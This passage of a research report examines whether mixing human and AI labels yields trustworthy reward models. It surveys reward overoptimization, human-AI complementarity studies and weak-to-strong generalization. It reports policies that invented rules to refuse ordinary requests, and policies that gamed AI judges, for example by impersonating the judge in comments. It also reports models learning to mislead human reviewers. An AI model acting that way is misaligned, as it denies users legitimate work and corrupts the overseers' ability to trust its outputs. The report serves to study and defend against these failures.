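Only a third of the labels favor the real fix, so the reward model scores the silencing patch about 0.7 points higher. The company could give the human labels more weight. They favor the real fix by 90, while the AI labels favor the silencing patch by 760, so each human label would have to count for more than 760/90, or about 8.4, AI labels for the real fix to score higher. Even at a weight of 10, the reward model would score the real fix higher only 52% of the time.

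Less reliable human labels need more weight. If reviewers were right on 60% of these pairs, as they are on the company's hard pairs, each human label would have to count for more than 38 AI labels. If people labeled no pairs of this kind, no weighting would help. The company can't work out the right weight unless it knows how often the judge is right on these pairs. If it knew the figure was 30%, it would do better to discard the judge's labels on these pairs.

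This arithmetic assumes that the reward model fits each class of cases separately. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every case, so human labels on other patches might teach it to penalize hiding a fault, and the wrong labels here might teach it to favor shortcuts elsewhere. How far correct labels carry over from one kind of case to another is an empirical question.

### Why a held-out test can miss the problem

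Developers usually test a reward model on human-labeled cases drawn the same way as the training set. If people labeled no silencing patches for training, the test won't contain any either.

Even when the test includes them, they may be too rare to notice. Suppose they appear in 1% of pairs, and the reward model gets all of those wrong and 92% of the rest right, for an overall accuracy of 91.1%. On a test of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 1.7 points, so the company could not tell this reward model from one that is right on 92% of all pairs.

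A narrow test set can also overstate how well a judge agrees with human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that reached 80% agreement on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

The test also measures the judge on outputs the policy produced before training, and the judge may do worse on later ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

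### Why training makes rare errors common

Reinforcement learning raises the frequency of high-scoring outputs, subject to a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training ran until it reached the best trade-off between the two, the frequency of each output would be proportional to

(starting frequency) × e^(r/β)

where r is the output's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that one patch in 1,000 silences an error, and that the reward model gives these patches the 0.7-point lead from the mixing example over all others, which score the same.

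| Penalty strength β | Silencing patches after training |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% |

A truly better kind of patch that started out equally rare and had the same lead would spread just as fast, so the penalty can't hold back the error without also holding back real improvements.

In practice, training can only reward a trick that the policy already produces sometimes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit first. For each known trick, they multiplied how often the untrained policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit a trick, it first exploited the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right trick in only six of those runs.

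The policy exploited the judge only on hard prompts. Nearly all its honest attempts failed on those prompts, so an accepted trick stood out more, and training reinforced it about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy prompts. The prompts were hard for the policy, but not necessarily for people. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the policy's earlier training because it almost never produced them by itself, so their results are weak evidence of how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

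A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was easier to exploit because it accepted the planted tricks more often. On hard prompts, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one.

### Reward overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured the effect of optimizing a policy against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' outputs with the gold model.

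The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This is called reward overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty strength). The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores.

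Random noise would not produce the fall. If a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, outputs with higher scores are still better on average, but by less than the scores suggest. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true scores, each extra point of score corresponds to an average real improvement of 0.8 points. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that something other than this simple kind of noise caused the fall. Consistent errors that the policy learns to trigger are an obvious candidate.

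Developers can't avoid the problem by dropping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on the labels.

### Policies trained against AI judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports similar results when an AI judge supplies the reward. Wang trained small policies on school mathematics problems in 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judges accepted more solutions as training went on, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about 4 percentage points and often fell. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The best of the four main judges accepted 22% of the larger policy's wrong answers before training and 54% late in training. One solution it accepted was correct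 until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points.

Those models were tiny by current standards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The policy began to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as in pairwise labeling.

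Better judges reduce the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had judges score answers to medical and science questions against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and measured the share of those credits that three frontier models all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% when gpt-oss-120b was.

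The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. A better judge also couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. Frontier models that followed the rubric preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained model, but those that judged overall quality without the rubric preferred the untrained model. Training had made the answers more complete, but less correct and less concise.

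*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Yale, reports the experiment that most closely matches hybrid labeling. With about 164,000 training examples, the experiment trained judges on labels from a trusted source, gpt-oss-120b, then used those judges to train policies. Among the judges that scored without reasoning first, the largest agreed closely with the trusted labels on held-out cases (0.88, where 1 is perfect). But every policy trained against a judge of this type ended up exploiting it. Larger judges delayed the exploitation, but neither size, rubrics nor a penalty on drift prevented it.

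Policies trained against judges that reasoned first also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b itself. One of them, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse the user's request, invent a rule that forbade it, and then praise its own refusal. On a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Newer judges may not reward this trick, and most people would recognize it at once.

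### Comparing the judge with a stronger one

A developer can watch for exploitation of the training judge by having a second judge score the policy during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, grading the policy's answers to unfamiliar tasks with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between their scores is a sign of exploitation. The size of the gap at any one time means little, because one judge may be more lenient, but a fixed difference in leniency can't make the gap widen.

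A steady gap is less informative because the policy may have found an error that both judges make. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained to write false refusals would have passed this check with GPT-4.1 as the second judge. Developers can test such monitors by giving the training judge known biases, so they know in advance which exploits a monitor should detect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed for this.

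### Fresh human labels

Having people label the current policy's outputs is a more direct remedy. Casper and colleagues describe RLHF as a loop in which people label new outputs, developers refit the reward model, and training continues. When the policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, the outputs that reveal the flaw become more common and so easier to find. If one patch in 1,000 silences an error, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing such a patch. Once half of the patches do, a sample of ten will almost certainly contain several.

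This is good evidence for the supporters' view in cases that people can check. Reviewers who look at the code can see that the fault is still there. The company then has to correct or remove the AI labels on such patches, because a few new human labels may be outweighed as the old ones were.

Fresh labels work less well when people can't see the error. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched flat images of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. More labels from the same viewpoint would have reinforced this behavior.

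Policies may also learn to convince people with text. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to write programs and others to answer questions about long stories. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, much like the checks reviewers had made in a pilot study. Computer science and engineering students then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They approved the trained model's programs 14 percentage points more often than the untrained model's, although correctness barely changed. They also approved wrong programs 18 points more often. For the stories, reviewers approved wrong answers about 24 points more often.

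The story result is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The policy saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore reward only how convincing an argument sounded. With full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the exploitation disappeared. It also disappeared when the newer model was given shortened stories, so the original finding is fragile.

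Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. The programming result is therefore the better evidence that training can make errors harder for people to spot, though it needs to be replicated.

The hypothetical company would need its security engineers to check a new sample of hard pairs after each round of training, even if reviewers supplied fresh labels, because the engineers' earlier verdicts were on the old policy's patches. At $150 a verdict, 200 verdicts in each of five rounds would cost $150,000.

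### Ensembles and limits on drift

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest. An unusual output then scores well only if all the models rate it highly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite earlier work in which ensembles and cautious scoring reduced overoptimization. But if all the reward models learned from the same AI labels, they will all tend to give the silencing patch its 0.7-point lead. Labels from different judges may not help much either, because Kohli found that judges make similar errors.

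Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point also reduces the harm. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on drift worked like stopping early, since the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The difficulty is knowing where to stop. Aouad and colleagues studied this with a setup like that of Gao, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The best real improvement a policy can achieve grows roughly as

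√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting model. Once K passes log M, further drift brings no more improvement and risks overoptimization. In the simplest version of the formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, enough for about 12% more improvement.

The formula still fits when labels contain random noise, but it does not cover consistent errors. A developer with millions of AI labels could use it to set a generous limit on drift even if the labels are consistently wrong about some class of cases.

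Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't depend on a judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric provided, and the developer measures how likely the policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the point where the frontier models rated the policy highest, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it. The signal shows when the policy has stopped learning from the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

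Kenton and colleagues tried a different remedy, training a critic to argue against each solution before the judge decided. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the policy's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on known answers. The critic's arguments had to be short, because without a word limit it learned to win the judge over by writing at length.

### Tracing the labels responsible

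When a developer finds a fault in the reward model, influence functions can help locate the labels that caused it. They estimate how the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted cases would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient on trusted set) · H⁻¹ · (gradient on the label)

Each gradient shows how the loss changes with the reward model's parameters, and H describes how the training loss curves around its minimum. A positive value means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted cases, so someone should check that label.

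*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation enough to use influence functions on language models, and applied them to Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. The trusted set consisted of cases where the better answer was the concise one, chosen to expose labels that favored length. Human checkers found that 47 of the 100 labels the method ranked as most harmful were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels chosen at random.

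The method can work with as few as 50 trusted cases, but they have to resemble the training data. In a test with planted errors, it ranked a wrong label above a correct one about 80% of the time. With trusted cases from another dataset, that rate fell to 62%, compared with 50% by chance.

The trusted cases also have to include the kind of fault the reward model misses. The company could use some of its engineers' 200 verdicts to trace harmful labels on the hard pairs. But if none of those verdicts involves a fault that appears only under heavy load, the method is unlikely to find the labels that trained the reward model to ignore such faults. The company should keep the remaining verdicts for testing, because testing the reward model on the same cases used to correct it would overstate its accuracy.

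## Whether people and AI together judge better than either

The company's reviewers and its AI judge both make mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones. If the company knew which of them to trust on each pair, its labels could be more accurate than either source alone. This is called complementarity, and it is the usual route to result (2), better labels on cases that people judge imperfectly. Three studies since 2025 have tested for it with hundreds of paid raters. Two of them measured the possible gain, which was around ten points, and found that routing captured a point or less.

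### The most that routing can gain

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, divide the cases on which people and AI differ into two groups. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of all cases on which people are right and the AI is wrong. The risk, R, is the share on which people are wrong and the AI is right. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either source had it, so its accuracy would be

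perfect router = (both right) + Ω + R

People alone score (both right) + Ω, and the AI alone scores (both right) + R. The perfect router therefore beats people by R and the AI by Ω, and its gain over the better of the two is

gain = min(Ω, R)

Suppose Ω is 30% and R is 2%. The perfect router would beat the AI by 30 points, but people alone would beat it by 28, so adding the AI would gain only two points over people alone.

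A real router sends some cases to people without knowing who is right. Its accuracy is

AI accuracy + (share sent to people where only they are right) − (share sent to people where only the AI is right)

The possible gain depends on how much the two sources' errors overlap, as well as on how accurate each source is. In the earlier example of hard pairs, the reviewers were right on 60% and the judge on 55%. If their errors are independent, only the reviewers are right on 27% of pairs (Ω) and only the judge is right on 22% (R), so a perfect router would score 82%. If the judge is right only where the reviewers are, R is zero and a perfect router would score 60%, the same as the reviewers alone.

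The perfect router's score overstates what a real router could achieve because it counts lucky guesses. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by flipping coins each score 50%, but a perfect router between them would score 75%. No real router could match that, because nothing distinguishes the lucky flips in advance. A high score for the perfect router is therefore only weak evidence that people and AI have different strengths.

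### A gain in fact-checking

The most favorable result comes from Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained for the task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and decided whether the sentence was accurate. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

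The 475 human raters were recruited online for general competence, not for skill at checking facts, and could search the web. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority verdict of five or six raters 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. Replacing the AI's verdict with the human majority's wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised accuracy to 89.3%.

All of that gain came from the 280 sentences, about 15% of the set, where the AI was unsure. People scored 71.3% on those and the AI 60.5%, although the AI was better on average across the whole set. A lead of 10.8 points on 15% of the sentences adds about 1.6 points overall. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they scored it on, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

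Raters then received various kinds of AI help on the sentences where the AI was unsure. The most effective kind, also one of the simplest, showed them the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with help and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The whole scheme reached 91.3% accuracy when it used the majority verdict of raters who had this help.

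That figure probably overstates the value of the evidence, because the team had opened this round to people who had taken part before, and practice raised accuracy considerably. In a later round, individual raters without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing to these practiced raters gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence. Routing still beat the AI alone, but the evidence added only 0.2 percentage points.

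Three raters with special training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. The study shows that AI and ordinary raters together can beat either alone, but it can't show that they beat the best human judgment, because any disagreement with the fact-checkers' verdict counted as an error. This is good evidence for result (2) but none for result (3), trustworthy labels on cases that people cannot judge.

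### Smaller gains on other tasks

Rishub Jain, a lead author of that study, later directed two projects that tested whether the result holds across a wider range of tasks. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), used 1,886 questions covering expert knowledge, facts, long documents, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving the user. The team left out one set of 300 questions that the AI got almost all right, and tested routing on 952 of the rest.

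On those 952 questions, the AI, GPT-5-mini, scored 68.9% and the majority of three human raters scored 49.9%. The best routing reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone. The study was far too small to tell whether a gain of that size was real. Routing also had fairly little room to improve on the AI, since people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

Routing found so few of those questions partly because the AI's confidence was uninformative where it mattered. A common measure of a confidence signal is the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The best signal scored about 0.8 on the lowest-confidence questions from all the tasks, but all 39 signals that Xu and colleagues tried scored about 0.5 on the deception tasks. Rescaling the confidence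 can't fix this, because it doesn't change how the answers rank.

Shi and colleagues published the largest study in October 2026. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items with some bearing on AI safety. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Three people judged each item without help. Their majority verdict and the answer of Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared as follows:

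| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect router would have scored 78.0%, a gain of 12.7 points over the AI. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, people would have been right on 62.5% of the items the AI got wrong, and the gain would have been 21.7 points. Shared errors reduced that gain by about two-fifths.

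This ceiling is probably higher than a developer would find in ordinary labeling. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, and rejected several on which AI was already about 95% accurate. Luck also accounts for part of it. One task, Attune, closely resembles the pairwise labeling used for reward models: raters had to guess which of two replies a user had preferred. On the test items, people were right 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, so neither was clearly better than a coin. A perfect router would have scored 70.4%, less than the 75% it would get from two coins. (The raters had not seen the earlier conversation, which may explain why they did so badly.)

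In practice, routing achieved very little of the possible gain. Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a task, a confidence signal, a way of rescaling that signal, and a pairing of people with an AI. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favors routing. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

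That average gives small and large tasks equal weight and includes some poor signals. A simple rule did better on all 3,163 test items pooled together. For each item, it used either Sonnet's five answers or the three people's answers, whichever set agreed more internally. This raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%, a small but statistically significant gain.

### Routing whole kinds of case

The results for individual tasks suggest a simpler way to divide the work. On the household-robot tasks, people scored 84.7% and Sonnet 78.3%. If Shi and colleagues had given all of those tasks to people and everything else to Sonnet, the overall score would have been about 68.0%, as good as their best router for that pairing.

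Among unsafe robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, Sonnet accepted 48 that people refused and refused only two that people accepted. Its confidence was little help in finding these errors. In 39 cases where people had correctly refused an unsafe task, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule based on consistency kept that answer. Ordinary raters can catch these errors, and correcting them could matter more for a reward model than the average gain suggests, because a policy learns to exploit consistent errors.

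A developer can find such a pattern by comparing people and the judge on a few hundred cases of each kind, which is more reliable than borrowing the pattern from someone else's study. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at spotting social manipulation, such as an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues wrote these and similar patterns into instructions for a language model that decided who should answer each question. On average, this routing scored about one point lower than using the AI for everything, though it beat the AI in one of the deception tasks.

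Switching to a better AI judge may also help more than adding people. On 240 factual questions, the best rule for combining people with Sonnet raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%, the clearest success among the routing results. But Gemini 3 Flash, the other AI in the study, scored 89.2% on the same questions by itself, and adding people raised its accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

### When people see the AI's answer

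Routing keeps the two judgments separate until one is chosen. Many labeling schemes instead show the AI's answer to the person who makes the final decision. This often makes people more accurate overall, but they may accept the AI's mistakes, which researchers call over-reliance.

A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the review found that people and AI together usually beat people alone but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, working with it improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54.

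Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, so Shi and colleagues report accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. They tested two kinds of help. One showed raters up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other broke the question into smaller ones and filled in answers to those the AI was confident about.

| | No help | Three answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
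|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| On items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| On items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved, because people did better on the items the AI got right. But Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the opportunity fell from 12.7% to 0.347 × 20.6%, or about 7.1%. The human labels had lost about two-fifths of their power to correct Gemini, yet a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that breaking questions up had improved them.

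In one case, an AI agent bought shares after an insider tip and then reported to its manager. The report mentioned the tip, so the answer key listed it as not deceptive. All three raters who worked without help agreed. The three who saw Sonnet's suggestions all chose the answer Sonnet favored, that the report was deceptive, although the right answer and a reason for it were also on the screen. Raters seldom chose the right suggestion when Sonnet favored a wrong one. In such cases on the deception task, which included this example, only 11% of the raters who picked a suggestion picked the right one.

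The size of the effect is uncertain because Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the different kinds of help. On some factual tasks, the assistants also could not search the web, while the AI they were compared with could. This probably explains much of the 26-point drop on one of those tasks when people saw three suggested answers.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. On questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance.

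Their other method of helping, which broke questions into parts, got every answer wrong on the deception tasks that the AI was least sure about. In one conversation, a gardening tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI split the task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

Over-reliance is hard to remove with warnings or money. Jain and colleagues told raters that the AI could be wrong and encouraged them to be critical. In one round they also offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who reached 80% accuracy. When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict still did clearly worse than raters without help. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered even practiced raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences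 from 74.1% to 70.0%.

### When help does improve on the AI

Some studies have found the opposite. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, along with answers from a model that was right 60% of the time. When people saw only the answers, they scored 48.5%. When a language model also explained the answers, they scored 72.5%, well above the first model's 60%. They accepted 89.2% of that model's right answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong.

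Explanations may have worked so well on LSAT questions because the questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can check an explanation against the question itself. Checking a claim about the outside world, or about how a program behaves under load, requires information from elsewhere.

A more practical example comes from courts, which may decide for the plaintiff when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, but only if the case meets certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared how well people, an AI assistant, and people using the assistant checked these requirements. People alone did worse than the AI on every requirement. People using the assistant did better than the AI on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some that people working alone had avoided.

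AI help seems safer when it gives people evidence without a verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI answers about a document were true. They relied on the answers more when they also saw AI explanations, and less when they also saw relevant passages, than when they had only the document. Both kinds of help saved time without lowering overall accuracy. But both somewhat lowered accuracy on answers that combined several pieces of information, so highlighting passages may not be enough for complex work.

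### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies differ less in their results than in how much room they left for improvement:

| Study | People | AI | Best routing | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues (test items, Sonnet) | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

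These figures are for people without help. Routing gained 1.6 points in the first study, 0.4 in the second and about 1 in the third.

The quality of the models' confidence estimates probably explains much of the difference. Jain and colleagues ran a model trained for a single task 50 times per sentence, and its confidence tracked its accuracy well. The later studies used general-purpose models on many tasks. A confidence of 70% may correspond to a different accuracy on a question about culture than on one about sabotage, so a threshold that suits one task can fail on another.

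The task and the raters' skill matter too. A person with a search engine can often establish whether a sentence is true even if the AI could not. Searching is much less useful for deciding whether an agent has hidden a theft among routine payments. Few of the raters in the study by Xu and colleagues could have answered its graduate-level science questions, and experts might have corrected the AI far more often. In the fact-checking study, practice alone raised accuracy by more than seven points, several times the gain from routing.

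Doubtful answer keys add some uncertainty. For one sabotage task, Xu and colleagues labeled an agent deceptive only if its hidden goal had succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed counted as innocent. Shi and colleagues later examined an item from the same source on which people had apparently over-relied on the AI. The AI had called the agent suspicious, and the transcript did contain the data theft the AI described. When the key to a yes-or-no question contains a mistake like this, a correct AI verdict counts as an error and anyone who disagreed with it gets credit.

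Supporters of hybrid labeling can fairly claim that result (2) is achievable. On a realistic task with a good confidence signal, people improved on a stronger AI while labeling only 15% of the cases. Ordinary people also noticed some of the AI's blind spots, such as the unsafe robot tasks. But adding people to a strong judge doesn't improve its labels by default, since on most tasks the gain was small or absent.

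The results support critics' claims that confidence often fails to identify the cases where people are needed, and that showing people the AI's answers makes their errors more like the AI's. But these studies do not prove that people and AI together can't judge better than either alone, because they tested only a few kinds of signal and help. They also provide little evidence about superhuman systems, because the answer key included only answers that people could establish.

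People can't improve on an AI judge's accuracy by more than its error rate, so the possible gain will usually shrink as AI judges improve. If the AI is right on 98% of cases, people can add at most two percentage points. Those two points could still be worth having if the remaining errors all lie in one direction.

### Testing a labeling scheme

The hypothetical company can run the same test on its own pairs. It needs three separate verdicts on each pair in a random sample: one from the AI judge, one from reviewers who have not seen the judge's answer, and one from a security engineer who has seen neither verdict. The engineers' verdicts serve as ground truth. On the hard pairs, reviewers who would normally answer "cannot judge" should also record a best guess, so that the company can check whether those guesses contain any information.

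The company can then fill in a table like the one for Sonnet to find the opportunity and the risk. If either is close to zero, it can stop, because no router will beat the better source by much. Otherwise, it should choose its routing rule on one part of the sample and measure the rule's accuracy on the rest. It should compare that accuracy with that of the better source, because a scheme that beats only the reviewers may be worse than the judge alone. It should also check whether a newer judge would do better than the combination.

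Small gains take a large sample to detect. Only pairs on which the router's label differs from the better source's label are informative. If that share is d and the sample has n pairs, the 95% margin of error on the gain is about

1.96 × √(d/n)

If the labels differ on 30% of the hard pairs, the 200 engineer verdicts the company already has give a margin of error of about 7.6 points, which is enough to detect a gain of ten points but not two. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 2,900 verdicts, which would cost over $430,000 at $150 each. The company may reasonably decide that a gain on the hard pairs isn't worth pursuing if it is too small to show up in a few hundred of them.

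If reviewers will see the judge's output, the company should randomly assign them to work with or without it and report their accuracy separately on pairs the judge got right and pairs it got wrong. Lower accuracy on the second group when reviewers see the output is a warning sign, even if overall accuracy rises. The company should also record how long each label takes, because every kind of help that Jain and colleagues tested made raters slower.

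Each pair should have the same number of reviewers in every group. Shi and colleagues nearly reached the wrong conclusion on one task because, in old data, the group without help had about seven ratings per question and the others had three. A majority vote of seven is more accurate than a majority vote of three, so help appeared to reduce accuracy. On another task, their software silently discarded 26% of the answers from people without help because those people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from one of the groups with help. That error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of help.

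The company should repeat the test when it changes the judge, and again after reviewers have had a few months of practice. In the fact-checking study, the help that worked best for new raters made no measurable difference to experienced ones.

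## Whether human labels on easier cases carry over to harder ones

Routing will probably fix few of the company's hard pairs. Supporters argue more convincingly that people may not need to check those pairs at all. A few thousand correct labels on easy pairs could train the reward model to score safe, working code higher. If the underlying language model is already good at analyzing code, the reward model could then apply the same standard to flaws that no reviewer would notice.

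Researchers have run two kinds of experiment on whether human labels on easier cases carry over to harder ones. In easy-to-hard experiments, they train a model on correct labels for easy cases and then test it on hard ones. In weak-to-strong experiments, they train a model on the flawed labels of a less capable labeler and check whether it becomes more accurate than those labels. Hybrid labeling depends on both kinds of generalization, because its human labels cover the easy cases and many of its AI labels on the hard cases are wrong.

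### Learning from a weaker labeler

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for human labelers and a large model as a stand-in for a future AI system. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. The standard score for such experiments is the performance gap recovered:

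PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of a copy of the large model trained on correct labels. Suppose the company's reviewers guess right on 60% of hard pairs, and a reward model trained on correct labels would reach 90%. A reward model trained on the reviewers' guesses that reached 75% would have a PGR of 0.5.

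On language tasks, GPT-4 nearly matched GPT-3.5 after training on labels from a model of GPT-2's ability, with an extra loss term that favored confident answers. Results were much worse on reward modeling, the task closest to hybrid labeling, where the large models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak labeler's performance and their own when trained on correct labels.

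A student can beat its teacher only by disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's advantage is at least as large as the disagreement between the two. But it also finds that an inaccurate or badly calibrated teacher limits the student, and that too much training on weak labels leads the student to copy the teacher's errors. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more when their errors differ from the teacher's.

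### A large gain that did not transfer reliably

The best recent result comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic experiment in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters, the strong student had four billion, and the task was to pick the better of two chat responses. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. In the company's example, those scores would mean 67% and 89% accuracy on the hard pairs.

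One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of case. It then combines the teacher's label with the student's own prediction from before training, giving the student's prediction more weight where the teacher seems unreliable. This resembles the corrections for an AI judge's error rates, except that it uses no correct labels.

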